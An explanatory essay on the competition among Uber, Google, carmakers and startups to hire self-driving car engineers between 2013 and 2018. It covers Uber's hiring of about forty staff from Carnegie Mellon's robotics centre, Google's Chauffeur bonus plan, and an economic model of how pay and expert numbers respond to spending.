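# The competition for self-driving engineers between Uber, Google and their rivals, and its effect on the pace of autonomous driving

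## Why so few people could build a self-driving car, and who wanted them

Between about 2013 and 2018, technology companies, carmakers and startups competed to hire the few engineers who knew how to build a self-driving car. Google and Uber were the best-known rivals, but Apple, Tesla, Toyota, General Motors (GM), Ford and the Chinese search company Baidu also took part. The companies recruited engineers from rivals and partners, often several at once (called poaching here, without moral judgement). They also paid very large bonuses, bought startups for their staff, and in a few cases went to court over what a departing engineer had taken.

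Uber, Google and their rivals all wanted to run a commercial driverless service, with paid rides open to the public and nobody in the vehicle ready to take over. Such services now exist, so we can ask whether moving experts from one employer to another brought them sooner, whether it spread the experts' knowledge or kept it from others, and who paid for it.

### The parts of a self-driving system

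Nearly every self-driving car of this period ran on a chain of separate programs, each passing its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain. It starts with readings from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Localisation software compares those readings with a detailed map, prepared in advance, to work out exactly where the car is. Perception software picks out other road users and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a safe and comfortable path, and control software turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

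Researchers had published methods for all of these parts, and *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) surveys them at length. The difficulty was making the parts work together. If a parked van hides half of a cyclist and the perception software detects her a second late, the prediction software has a second less of her movement to work from, and the planner may brake too hard or not at all. A team could also improve its own part without improving the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception software may score well on detecting objects in ways that barely help the planner.

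Engineers tuned each part of the system by hand, and could spend years adding rules for rare situations that a human driver handles without thinking. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project until 2016, said it was "comparatively easy to get to the point where it mostly works", and that the hard part was getting it to work all the time. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in 2016 that some of what a self-driving car needed had not been invented yet. Firms wanted engineers who had already tried things on a real car and knew which of them failed, because they couldn't write a specification for uninvented technology and hand it to good general programmers.

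(Some of this particular skill has since lost its value. Tesla replaced its chain of hand-written rules with a single neural network in 2024, and by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account much of the industry is going the same way. Nobody hiring in 2015 could count on that.)

### The DARPA contests

Few people had such experience because few sponsors had funded the work for some years. Research on automated road driving went back decades, but much of it faded after a successful American demonstration in 1997, according to Urmson's *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*. Research money moved to military projects, while carmakers slowly brought driver-assistance features to market.

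The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the Pentagon, revived interest in self-driving cars with a race. Congress wanted a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but in 2002 the National Research Council had judged that goal out of reach. Urmson later told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) that when DARPA announced the race in 2003, roboticists generally thought it was too hard. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. The best covered about seven and a half miles, and no one won the $1 million prize (DARPA, 2014).

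Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, four of them inside the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, and two cars from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh came second and third. In November 2007 DARPA held the final of its next contest, the Urban Challenge, on mock city streets at a disused air base in California. The cars had to cover 60 miles among moving traffic and obey the state's driving rules. Eleven of 89 teams reached the final, and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won with a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, and Stanford came second.

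Each round added something that later cars kept. In 2005 several of the successful teams combined aerial images of the route with live sensor data, and Stanford used machine learning to recognise rough ground and slow down for it. In 2007 Velodyne's new lidar swept 64 lasers around the car and took more than a million distance measurements a second. Digital maps let the cars anticipate where other vehicles would go at a junction. Urmson describes Google's later system as building on the same themes. So a veteran of these teams had helped to build an early version of most of the chain, though for contests that Badue and colleagues call far simpler than everyday traffic.

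The carmakers, some of which had sponsored these people, might have hired them. But in the recession of 2008 carmakers cut their research budgets, and GM, the lead corporate sponsor of the Carnegie Mellon team, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Google had money, and that year its co-founder Larry Page, who had flown in to watch the 2007 final, asked Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, to assemble a group. According to New Equipment Digest (2017), Thrun's first hires were all Urban Challenge alumni: Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov. In October 2010 the team had roughly 15 members, eight of whom had past or present ties to Carnegie Mellon. Google called the project Chauffeur and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016.

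### How many experts there were

Nobody took a census of the field, so the available figures are head counts that measure slightly different things. The best is a Reuters review of LinkedIn profiles from March 2016, carried in Fortune's *Google's Self-Driving Car Team Beefs Up Auto Experience* (2016), which found at least 170 people on Google's team. That number is too low for the whole team, since some members will have had no public profile, but too high for experts, since it included people who worked on purchasing and exterior design. *Google is coming!* (2016), by the consultancy Zinnov, put the team at around 350 engineers five months later, but that number came from Zinnov's own database, and the Reuters method is easier to judge.

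The other large group was at Carnegie Mellon. Its National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), an applied robotics laboratory, had roughly 150 researchers in early 2015, according to Popular Science's *Uber Powerful*, published that September. Many of them worked on autonomous mowers, harvesters and excavators rather than road cars.

Together the two groups come to about 320. As a rough check, the eleven finalist teams in the 2007 contest had a few dozen members each, which makes perhaps 300 or 400 people, though many were students who may not have stayed in the field. Other laboratories and young startups would add some, but the groups overlap. A fair guess is that several hundred people in the United States had relevant experience by the middle of the decade, and that far fewer had taken a complete car through traffic. By November 2017 more than 40 companies held Californian permits to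 test self-driving cars, so 320 people would have been enough for only about eight per company.

Training more such people took time. William "Red" Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's contest teams, told Popular Science that it took him ten years to produce them. Firms still managed to grow faster than that. Uber's self-driving unit, later called the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), went from 40 researchers in 2015 to a workforce of 1,000 by the company's 2019 stock-market filing, VentureBeat reported. Most of those thousand cannot have been contest veterans. The firms fought over the few experienced people around whom they could build a team.

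### Why each firm wanted them

Uber wanted self-driving cars to eliminate the cost of drivers. Kalanick said in 2014 that with no "other dude in the car," a ride would become cheaper than owning a vehicle. In August 2016 he told the reporter Biz Carson that if a rival reached driverless service first and offered cheaper rides, "then Uber is no longer a thing." He admitted in the same interview that Uber was still catching up (Carson, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*). Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, also expected the technology to be unevenly distributed.

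Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, disagreed. It also paid human drivers, but it thought the market was big enough for more than one company (Fortune, 2016). Events have supported Lyft's view so far. Uber (2026) reports partnerships with more than 25 developers of self-driving vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one winner would keep the technology to itself. But right or wrong, Kalanick's belief that second place would be fatal explains why Uber was in such a hurry and had little patience for training its own experts.

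Google's work on the car began as research. Thrun recalled that Page wanted a new home for innovation inside the company, and the car was its first project. The commercial purpose came later. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through suburban Austin in one of Google's prototypes, and Waymo (2016) called that ride the signal to shift from foundational technical work towards launching a company. Waymo saw uses for the technology in private cars, ride-hailing, freight and links to public transport. This new purpose also changed whom Google hired. By the time of the Reuters count, more than 40 team members had worked in the car industry, and John Krafcik, formerly head of Hyundai's American business, was in charge of assembling the group. Google lost people to poaching in these years, but it also poached a fair number from others.

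After years of little concern about self-driving cars, carmakers wanted these engineers mostly because they feared being left behind. Larry Burns, GM's research chief at the time of the contests, said that industry executives had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040, and that Google brought it forward by at least a decade. Burns was consulting for Waymo when he said this, which is a reason to discount his claim about Google. In 2012 Ford's leaders still regarded self-driving cars as a frivolous Silicon Valley project, according to a 2016 Fortune feature, which found "hype, hope, fear, and insecurity" among carmakers by then. Carmakers' own engineers had concentrated on systems that help a driver who stays in charge, so the companies had to look outside for expertise in fully driverless cars.

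In March 2016, GM agreed to buy the startup Cruise for more than $1 billion, according to a source close to the deal (Primack and Korosec, 2016). Toyota built a research institute instead, promising it $1 billion over five years (Fortune, 2016). The institute's first technical team included James Kuffner, a former head of Google's robotics division (Toyota, 2016). Two months after announcing that team, Toyota announced that the institute had added the whole 16-member software team of Jaybridge Robotics (Toyota, 2016).

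Apple's reasons are harder to document because it kept its car project, Titan, secret. A reasonable guess is that it feared missing the next large market. It hired many engineers from Detroit carmakers and their suppliers, then cut the project back in 2016 as costs and headcount rose, according to Fortune's *A Group of Apple Engineers Are Leaving to Join Car Startup Zoox* (2017). Unlike the others, Tesla was already selling cars to the public. By 2017 Elon Musk claimed that every new Tesla had the hardware for full autonomy, but the company still lacked the software.

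### The main moves, 2013 to 2018

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Google buys eight robotics companies, among them SCHAFT of Japan. |
| Early 2015 | Uber opens a research centre in Pittsburgh and, by Popular Science's count, hires 40 or 50 people from NREC. |
| July 2015 | Google hires Andy Warburton, formerly of Tesla and Jaguar, to head vehicle engineering. |
| September 2015 | John Krafcik joins Google's car project. |
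| November 2015 | Toyota commits $1 billion to its new research institute. |
| January 2016 | Toyota names James Kuffner, formerly of Google, to the institute's first team. |
| March 2016 | Toyota takes on the Jaybridge Robotics software team. |
| March 2016 | GM agrees to buy Cruise. |
| August 2016 | Chris Urmson leaves Google. |
| August 2016 | Uber buys Otto, a self-driving truck startup that Anthony Levandowski co-founded after leaving Google. |
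| 2016 | Apple cuts back Project Titan; hundreds of engineers leave, lose their jobs or move to other work. |
| Early 2017 | Urmson, Sterling Anderson of Tesla and Drew Bagnell of Uber found Aurora. |
| February 2017 | Ford commits up to $1 billion to Argo AI, whose co-founder Bryan Salesky came from Google. |
| Spring 2017 | Wang Jing, head of Baidu's self-driving unit, leaves and co-founds the startup JingChi. |
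| August 2017 | Bloomberg reports that 17 Apple engineers have moved to the startup Zoox. |
| August 2018 | Doug Field, Tesla's engineering chief, returns to Apple. |

A few people account for much of this. Kuffner had been on the Carnegie Mellon faculty and in Google's original group of 15 before he went to Toyota. Salesky had led the software work on Boss. Of Thrun's first five hires, Urmson and Levandowski had left by the end of 2016, while Montemerlo and Dolgov were still at Waymo in November 2017, when it employed at least eight veterans of the contests. Others had gone straight into startups. Jesse Levinson, who wrote algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car, co-founded Zoox, and Edwin Olson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's team co-founded the shuttle company May Mobility (Shift Magazine, 2019).

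## How Uber hired a third of a university robotics centre

In early 2015 about 40 of NREC's staff left for Uber, just as Uber and Carnegie Mellon were announcing a research partnership. NREC had lost engineers to industry before, but never dozens at once. The case is unusually well documented for a hire of this kind, and there are rough figures for the laboratory's losses.

### How contracts paid for NREC

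NREC opened in 1996 as a largely self-governing arm of the university, some distance from the main campus. *Hitting the Books* (Davies, 2021), an excerpt from a history of the field, describes how its engineers took ideas from the university's other laboratories and developed them until paying customers could rely on the results. They did not do research that led to dissertations or tenured posts. One team built a machine that graded strawberry plants on a conveyor belt and sorted them with jets of air. Another built Crusher, a six-wheeled military vehicle for DARPA that drove itself over trenches, rock piles and cars.

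Clients including the army, NASA and the tractor maker John Deere paid for the work. At the end, both sides had a proof of concept they could turn into a product or license to others. Such projects brought in an average of $27 million a year between the fiscal years 2011 and 2015, according to university figures in *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016).

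This income depended heavily on people in two jobs. One was the principal investigator, the researcher who answers to the funder for a grant. If she leaves, somebody else has to take over the project or the funding may be lost. The other was the "commercialization specialist". NREC had eight of them, who convinced clients that a project could become a product and then helped to get it going. A May 2015 report in The Verge, reproduced by Tech News Tech Gadgets (2018), compared them to the partners in a law firm. A rival that hired people in these jobs would take future contracts as well as current staff.

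### Uber's approach to the staff

Uber's Jeff Holden began looking in early 2014 for a team to match Google's, and soon settled on Pittsburgh. He first approached Carnegie Robotics, a small company whose founder, John Bares, had directed NREC for thirteen years. According to Davies, Bares and his colleagues told him that a self-driving car would be harder, slower and more expensive to build than Uber seemed to think. Holden persisted through the autumn, and by the end of the year Uber had hired Bares and most of his staff and licensed Carnegie Robotics' intellectual property.

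Uber could have become a customer of NREC, as John Deere was, but Kalanick wanted a team inside Uber with no other work to do. The choice mattered for everyone else because a laboratory that works on contract keeps its engineers and can use some of what they learned on the next client's project, while an employer gets all of its engineers' time and can keep the results to itself.

Bares needed more people than Carnegie Robotics had, and he knew whom to ask because he had run NREC for thirteen years. He and Holden started talking to its engineers in late 2014. They offered work on a single project, self-driving cars for ordinary streets, at two or perhaps three times the salary. Nobody would have to move house, since Uber was setting up in a former chocolate factory that shared NREC's parking lot. *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015) reports that one researcher told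 the Wall Street Journal that some scientists had offers of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Some of the staff may have needed little persuading. Le Goues (2015), in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point*, wrote that NREC's people were already interested in moving to the private sector. She worked at Carnegie Mellon, though not in robotics, and said her knowledge of the deal was limited. Still, engineers who had spent years building robots for paying customers were not giving up an academic career by going to Uber.

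A few people, mostly software developers, left in January 2015, and then a whole team followed. Most of those who remained did not yet know that Uber was next door.

### The partnership and the departures

On 2 February 2015 Uber and Carnegie Mellon University announced their partnership (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). Uber would create an Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh, and its technologists would work with the university's faculty, staff and students on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, at NREC and elsewhere. Uber also promised money for faculty chairs and graduate fellowships. The two sides planned a launch event for the following weeks, but it had still not taken place in May.

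The announcement did not mention that Uber was hiring NREC's staff. About forty of them resigned that month, so the partners were promising joint work at a laboratory as many of the people who might have done it were leaving. It is unclear how much the university's leaders knew when they agreed to the partnership. Le Goues recalled that the scale of the hiring surprised everyone, which suggests they had expected to lose some people but not so many.

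Tony Stentz, the best-known of those who left, had been at the centre since 1997 and its director for nearly five years. David Stager, who had also been there since 1997, became Uber's lead systems engineer. Six of the centre's eight commercialization specialists left, including Jean-Sébastien Valois, who had been there for nearly twelve years. Of the other two, Herman Herman took over as director on 23 February and one stayed in the same job.

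The deal included a transition period in which some of the departing engineers stayed on part-time to finish existing projects. One NREC employee told The Verge anonymously that these engineers could move freely around the building and that nobody checked what they were working on: "Is it for CMU? Is it for Uber? None of us here know." This is one person's complaint, and some of those Uber had not picked were resentful. But the arrangement did leave people with two employers in the same field, a few steps apart, and it's hard to see how colleagues could have told which one they were working for at any given time.

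### How many people left

Published counts of the people who left range from 40 to "more than fifty", and counts of those who stayed vary even more. According to Kell, The Wall Street Journal counted six principal investigators and 34 engineers, out of more than 100 engineers and scientists. Reuters also counted 40, but as four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians. The two breakdowns can both be right, because a principal investigator, who leads a funded project, need not be on the faculty.

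The Verge put the number at about 50, roughly a third of NREC's staff at the end of 2014, which implies a staff of about 150. This figure is probably higher partly because it covers more of the university. The Verge described the hires as people from Carnegie Mellon, and TechCrunch, in an early report quoted by NBC Bay Area, wrote that Uber was hiring more than fifty senior scientists "from Carnegie Mellon as well as" NREC. TechCrunch's source was also describing hiring still in progress. Reuters's figure of 40 is better for NREC itself, because NREC's new director and the dean both spoke to Reuters for that article.

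NREC more likely had 150 staff before the departures than just over 100. Herman told Motherboard in 2016 that after steady hiring he had about 115 people. If NREC had started with 150 and lost 40, he would have needed a net gain of only about five to reach that number. If it had started with 105, he would have had to add 50 people to the remaining 65 while the laboratory's income was far below normal. The lower figure may count only engineers and scientists, or it may just be a cautious minimum.

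Uber hired between a quarter and two-fifths of the laboratory's staff, depending on who is counted. "A third" is a fair summary, but it understates the loss of senior people.

### What a team carries that single hires do not

Engineers who have built a robot together share a lot of knowledge that they never wrote down. If the perception software sometimes reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the engineer who writes the planning software learns which reports the robot should brake for, partly from data and partly from knowing how her colleague tuned the detector. A newcomer can read the code for both programs, but it doesn't record the versions the two engineers tried and dropped. He also won't know yet whose warnings to take seriously before a test.

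Economists have tried to measure the value of such familiarity. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) studied star security analysts, who assess shares and bonds for investment firms. Stars who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was most pronounced for those who moved alone and those who joined a less capable firm. Stars who brought teammates showed no significant decline.

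In 2014 Uber had an app, drivers and money but no robotics laboratory, which made it a less capable firm in the relevant sense. Groysberg and colleagues' evidence suggests that a star hired alone from NREC would have been a poor hire. But the evidence comes from analysts, not roboticists, and the analysts weren't assigned to move alone or in groups, so those who could bring a team along may have been stronger to begin with.

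Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided that sort of problem by studying partnerships that ended because an inventor died. People often stop working together because the work is going badly, so comparing all inventors whose partnerships ended with those whose partnerships lasted would be misleading. The researchers used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. They then compared the co-inventors of the dead (14,150 people) with those of the living matches (13,350). Before the deaths, the two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths.

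Eight years after a co-inventor died, inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. Most of the loss was in work that the pair would have done together. A comparison with colleagues who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor ruled out disruption of the whole firm as the main cause. The data also favoured the explanation that partnerships become more valuable as the partners gain experience of working together, rather than that some pairs are simply a good match from the start. The study's term for this value is team-specific capital, which means skills and knowledge that are useful only with particular collaborators.

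If that holds for roboticists, then people like Stentz and Stager, who had spent about eighteen years in one laboratory, had a great deal of it. Uber kept much of it intact by hiring whole groups and putting them under Bares, who had been the laboratory's director for much of that time. Inventors in general also seem to keep working with the same people when they can. Jaravel and colleagues took teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and examined their members' other patents from around that time. Even among those belonging to a different company, about 22% included another member of the same team.

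The study is just as relevant to the engineers who stayed at NREC, since they had lost their collaborators. The 15% figure won't transfer directly, because the study measured the effect of a single collaborator's death. NREC's engineers lost many colleagues at once, but a former colleague across the parking lot can still answer questions.

Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, give the most favourable evidence for moving a team whole. They followed American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but team inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This does not establish that the NREC hire was a net gain for robotics, because the teams at bankrupt firms may have had to leave anyway, whereas NREC was still in business, and some of Uber's gain from keeping groups together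 was a loss to the colleagues they left.

### What NREC lost

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, described "a tough period of three weeks" in which the university worked out how to carry on with its research. Moore had himself left Carnegie Mellon for Google and built up its Pittsburgh office before he became dean. TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* repeated his remark in June 2015 and warned that the university might lose millions in federal research money because the scientists named to lead the work had left. When Popular Science visited that spring, two engineers were preparing a disaster-response robot for a DARPA contest while the other machines in the hall stood unattended.

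Press reports gave different figures for the financial damage to NREC. The Robot Report wrote in September 2015 that the centre had $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, without senior staff to oversee them. Higher Ed Dive, summarising the Wall Street Journal, put the loss of research funding at more than $10 million and added that NREC needed to raise salaries at once to keep more people from leaving. The $13 million was at risk rather than lost. Some of it may well have become part of the lost funding, so the two figures should not be added together.

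The university's annual totals are a better guide. NREC's funding fell from the average of $27 million to a projected $14 million in the fiscal year after the departures, a drop of 48%. The university expected it to recover to $17 million the year after. Funding fell by a larger proportion than staff did on any of the counts above. This would make sense if Uber had hired the people who brought in the money, and six of the eight commercialization specialists had left. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since contracts end and the DARPA contest was finishing that summer, but it is unlikely that most of it was coincidence.

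The losses varied widely between projects. Herman told Motherboard that a ten-person project that lost two members could recover quickly, and many of the Defense Department projects were like that. Teams that lost 90% of their members had little left to rebuild from. NREC ended two projects, though Herman said it first delivered what it had promised the clients. This fits the research on teams rather well. If the same 40 departures had been spread thinly across every project, NREC might not have ended any.

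### The university's reply

The university responded calmly in public, calling NREC "one of the premier robotics facilities in the nation, with a bright future". Martial Hebert, who directed the university's Robotics Institute, acknowledged that the need to reorganise was a "slightly negative part", but said Uber's arrival showed that robotics had matured as an industry. Officials had good reason to play down the departures because they had a partnership to protect, but some clients also seemed unconcerned. GM had worked with Carnegie Mellon on self-driving technology since 2000 and had recently renewed its contract. Its spokesman told TribLIVE that the departures would not affect the work, because "the agreement we have is with the university."

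GM's point has some merit. A contract with a university continues after the people working on it leave, provided the university can replace them. NREC was trying to do so, and in June 2015 it was advertising an "immediate" need for a senior software engineer with experience of testing autonomous mining vehicles. By September it was filling vacancies and adding new positions, while Uber, next door, was advertising 24 kinds of engineering job.

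That month Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a new faculty chair and three fellowships in robotics, as Walters (2015) announced in *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships*. Uber had promised such support in February, before the hiring became a scandal, so the gift was not purely an apology. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Here’s why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon*, wrote that it could be seen as an attempt to make amends, and Herman later said something similar. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggested a more practical motive, which was that the university was the best source of Uber's next employees.

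The gift was small compensation for the departures. NREC's income in the first year after them was about $13 million below its earlier average, a shortfall more than twice the size of the gift. The money also went to a professor and doctoral students, so it did not directly help NREC, where engineers did contract work.

### What became of the partnership and of NREC

In March 2016, more than a year after the joint research was announced, faculty and administrators told Reuters that Uber and the university had not worked together on a single project. Moore said that they just hadn't got around to it. Uber had meanwhile made a similar agreement on mapping and vehicle safety with the University of Arizona, where research was already under way. Thomas Koch, the dean of the college concerned, told Reuters that Uber had neither made the college a gift nor hired its staff. Two cases prove little,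 but they suggest that Uber could run a research partnership when it wanted one, and in Pittsburgh it already employed the people it would have partnered with.

NREC at least partly recovered. In the same month, the university announced four new federal research projects worth more than $11 million over three years. Even if all of that went to NREC, it was under $4 million a year, less than a third of the shortfall. Later that year, Herman said the publicity had brought in companies that had never heard of the laboratory. He told Motherboard about a recent project in which a self-flying Black Hawk helicopter carried a driverless six-wheeled vehicle to a remote site and set it down to survey the area, and about two more for John Deere. Herman wasn't sure whether a real collaboration with Uber would have gone better, and thought a forced one might have been worse.

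Moore told Reuters that he was "very happy how this all ended out", though as a dean he had reason to sound positive. The university then expected $17 million for NREC's next year, still 37% below the old average, but NREC avoided the closure that some had feared. Uber owned the unit it had built around NREC's people for less than six years before selling it to Aurora in December 2020, a sale that Crowe (2020) discussed in *Why did Aurora buy Uber ATG?*.

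## What firms paid, and whether higher pay produced more experts

In February 2015, the month NREC's engineers resigned, Chris Urmson emailed Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to say that Uber was acquiring people he had wanted Google to hire more than a year earlier. He wrote that he "was denied the opportunity to do so". Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* quoted the email when it came out in court three years later. Urmson names nobody in the quoted passages, but the timing suggests he meant the NREC engineers in Pittsburgh.

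Google could have afforded them, since by the end of that year it was paying some members of its own car team bonuses worth millions of dollars. Uber, Apple and the carmakers were bidding for the same people. The high pay might have drawn newcomers into the field as well as moving existing experts between firms, but how many it drew depended on how quickly people could learn the work.

### Google's Chauffeur bonus plan

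In 2010, soon after it unveiled its first self-driving vehicle, Google started a plan that tied part of the car team's pay to the project. Sebastian Thrun helped to design the plan. Google's ordinary shares rose and fell with its advertising business, so they gave an engineer on the project little financial reason to care whether the car worked. The fullest account of the plan, a February 2017 Bloomberg report carried by The Independent, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Uber's lawyers dated the plan to 2011, after Google had bought two of Anthony Levandowski's companies, according to Courthouse News. Google may have settled the terms then.

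Google gave some team members bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and set these awards aside in a special entity. After several years, it multiplied each person's accumulated awards by a number based on its periodic valuations of the project, and paid out some or all of the result.

In late 2015 Google multiplied one team member's awards, built up over four years, by 16. If the awards had been $250,000 a year (an invented figure), they would have totaled $1 million, and the multiplier would have raised the payout to $16 million. The additional $15 million would have come from the rise in Google's own valuation of the project.

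Bloomberg could not establish exactly what Google measured, but payouts grew rapidly once the project passed certain milestones. Commercial release was not one of them, as Dice's *Google Shows You Can Pay Tech Pros Too Much* (2017) also pointed out. By 2015 Google's cars had driven more than a million miles autonomously and carmakers had announced plans of their own. This made the project look very valuable, although a paid service for the public was still years away.

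The largest known payout went to Levandowski. Waymo (2017) put it at about $120 million in a list of questions it wanted to ask him at trial. According to an Uber filing quoted by Gizmodo, he received roughly $50 million in December 2015 and $70 million in August 2016. He probably received far more than anyone else, though when lawyers asked Page whether any other employee had received a bonus of $100 million or more, he couldn't say (Jalopnik's *This One Paragraph Illustrates The Insane Payouts*).

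Alphabet, Google's parent company, never published the total cost. Its operating expenses for the last quarter of 2015 rose by about $800 million, or 14%, to $6.6 billion. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, attributed the rise mainly to research and development, particularly to "project milestones" in ventures begun several years earlier. One of Bloomberg's sources said she meant the car team's pay. If so, the payouts in that quarter probably came to hundreds of millions of dollars at most.

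### Why the payouts made leaving easier

A deferred bonus keeps people in their jobs only until the employer pays it. Once the engineer in the example has received her $16 million, Google has only her salary and future awards to keep her. She can also afford to work for a startup that may fail, or to found one. Bloomberg's sources said that several veterans no longer needed the job security, and two of them called the payouts "F-you money".

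Levandowski left in January 2016, seven months before the second, larger instalment of his payment arrived. Waymo later alleged that he had been recruiting its staff for his own company, Otto, while collecting the money (IoT World Today (2017)). The plan also rewarded people for the value of the whole project, which depended only loosely on any one person's work. Pierre Droz, a Google engineer, testified that Levandowski had for a long time been "rarely at work" and left much of the laser team's management to others. Droz's employer was suing over Levandowski's conduct at the time, but nothing in the published description of the plan would have prevented such absences.

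Another weakness was that Google based payments on its own valuation of the project. Uber's lawyers argued that Levandowski had good reason to fear a low valuation or no bonus. They also suggested that he had downloaded thousands of confidential files to make sure he was paid, without explaining how this would have worked (Fortune (2017)). Employees who suspect their employer of marking down their pay are less likely to stay.

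Staff had many other reasons to leave. Some were frustrated with the pace of progress, some doubted the new leader, John Krafcik, and some wanted to start their own companies. In February 2015, ten months before the large payouts, Urmson complained to the founders that "we have stopped playing to win". In January 2016, 18 days before he left, Levandowski told Page that Google was quickly losing its technical advantage.

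The departures may also have been less serious than they looked. A former member of the team wrote in *Uber buys Otto, folks leave Google, Ford goes big, Tesla dumps MobilEye* in August 2016 that most of the people leaving were among the first 20 to join, and that the team had since become huge. Early members of any growing project tend to move on. But they had also had the longest time to accumulate awards, so the bonuses could explain the pattern equally well.

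On 19 August 2016, after news of Uber's purchase of Otto, Dmitri Dolgov, one of Thrun's first hires, emailed colleagues to warn that staff now had "interesting and plentiful exit opportunities" at companies such as Baidu, Didi and Lyft. He added that Google looked "less competitive from the financial perspective". Google had paid the team too much for the years up to 2015, money that staff would keep if they left, but rivals were now offering more for the years ahead.

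The payouts probably affected when people left more than whether they left. Dolgov and Mike Montemerlo stayed, though they had been on the project from the start and so presumably had large awards too. But for a colleague who already wanted to found a company, several million dollars removed the main obstacle.

When the project became Waymo in December 2016, it replaced the plan with a pay structure that treated all employees alike. Google could instead have kept the multiplier and delayed payment until the public could buy rides. That would have preserved the incentive to stay, but engineers would have had to wait an unknown number of years while other firms offered them money immediately. The generous valuation itself may not have been a mistake. Ludlow and Kirchfeld (2026) reported in *Waymo seeking about $16 billion near $110 billion valuation* that in February 2026 Waymo was seeking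 investment at a valuation of nearly $110 billion.

### What an expert cost

Google's leaders knew that competitors were trying to hire their staff. On the first day of the trial in February 2018, Uber's lawyer showed the jury internal Google emails, including some to and from Page and Brin. The emails included complaints that rivals, including Uber, were "stalking our folks" and would spend heavily to close the gap. Transport Topics' *Waymo, Uber Trade Barbs in Court Over Trade-Secret Theft Suit* does not attribute the phrase to either founder. The lawyer chose the emails to suggest that Waymo was suing because it was losing people, but the worry in them looks genuine.

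The best-known price for an expert came from Thrun, who by then ran the online education company Udacity. In September 2016 he told the news site Recode that "the going rate for talent these days is $10 million", meaning per person. A longer extract from the interview in Broderick (2016), *How's that High School Diploma Treating You?*, shows that he based the number on company acquisitions. Uber had just bought Otto, which had 70 employees, for almost $700 million, and Thrun regarded that deal and GM's purchase of Cruise as mostly purchases of talent.

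So $10 million was the price of a company divided by its number of employees, not a salary. Most of those employees will have received far less, since the price of a company goes to its shareholders. The calculation also ignores the value of any technology the buyer acquired. Thrun had a commercial interest, too. When he told Recode that the broad set of skills companies wanted was "just not there" (Stockhouse (2016)), Udacity was about to start a course teaching them.

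Ordinary salaries were much lower. *Udacity's self-driving car engineering degree lures over 11,000 hopefuls* (Sage and Lienert, 2016) reported an average of $138,000 for a self-driving car engineer, citing the salary-tracking site Paysa. The $16 million payout to one engineer was about 116 times that amount. Dice put the average for American technology workers that year at $96,370. Self-driving car engineers therefore earned 43% more, though some of the difference must reflect higher qualifications and the cost of living in Silicon Valley.

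The bonuses were so much larger than the salaries because the millions went to the few veterans, while a competent programmer on the perception team earned roughly the going rate for good programmers.

### How extra spending divides between people and pay

The total that firms spend on experts each year equals the number of experts they employ multiplied by average pay. If that total doubles, firms must be employing more experts, paying them more, or both.

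The split depends on how many people enter the field when pay rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, e. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people available rises by about e%, so N = k × w^e, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives S = k × w^(1+e), so pay grows in proportion to S^(1/(1+e)) and the number of experts in proportion to S^(e/(1+e)).

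If the firms double their spending, the results for different elasticities are as follows.

| Elasticity of supply (e) | Increase in experts | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.07 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.14 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

With e = 0.2, doubling spending produces only about 12% more experts, each earning about 78% more. Nobody has measured e for self-driving engineers, but Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, estimated something close to it for American inventors in general. They used the stock market's reaction to patents to measure what inventors in each field could hope to gain. When the average value of a field's patents rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by 0.14%. The response was 0.17% between 1970 and 1995 but only 0.07%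 from 1996 to 2019. Patent values are not the same as pay, so using 0.07 and 0.14 as values of e in the table is only a rough approximation.

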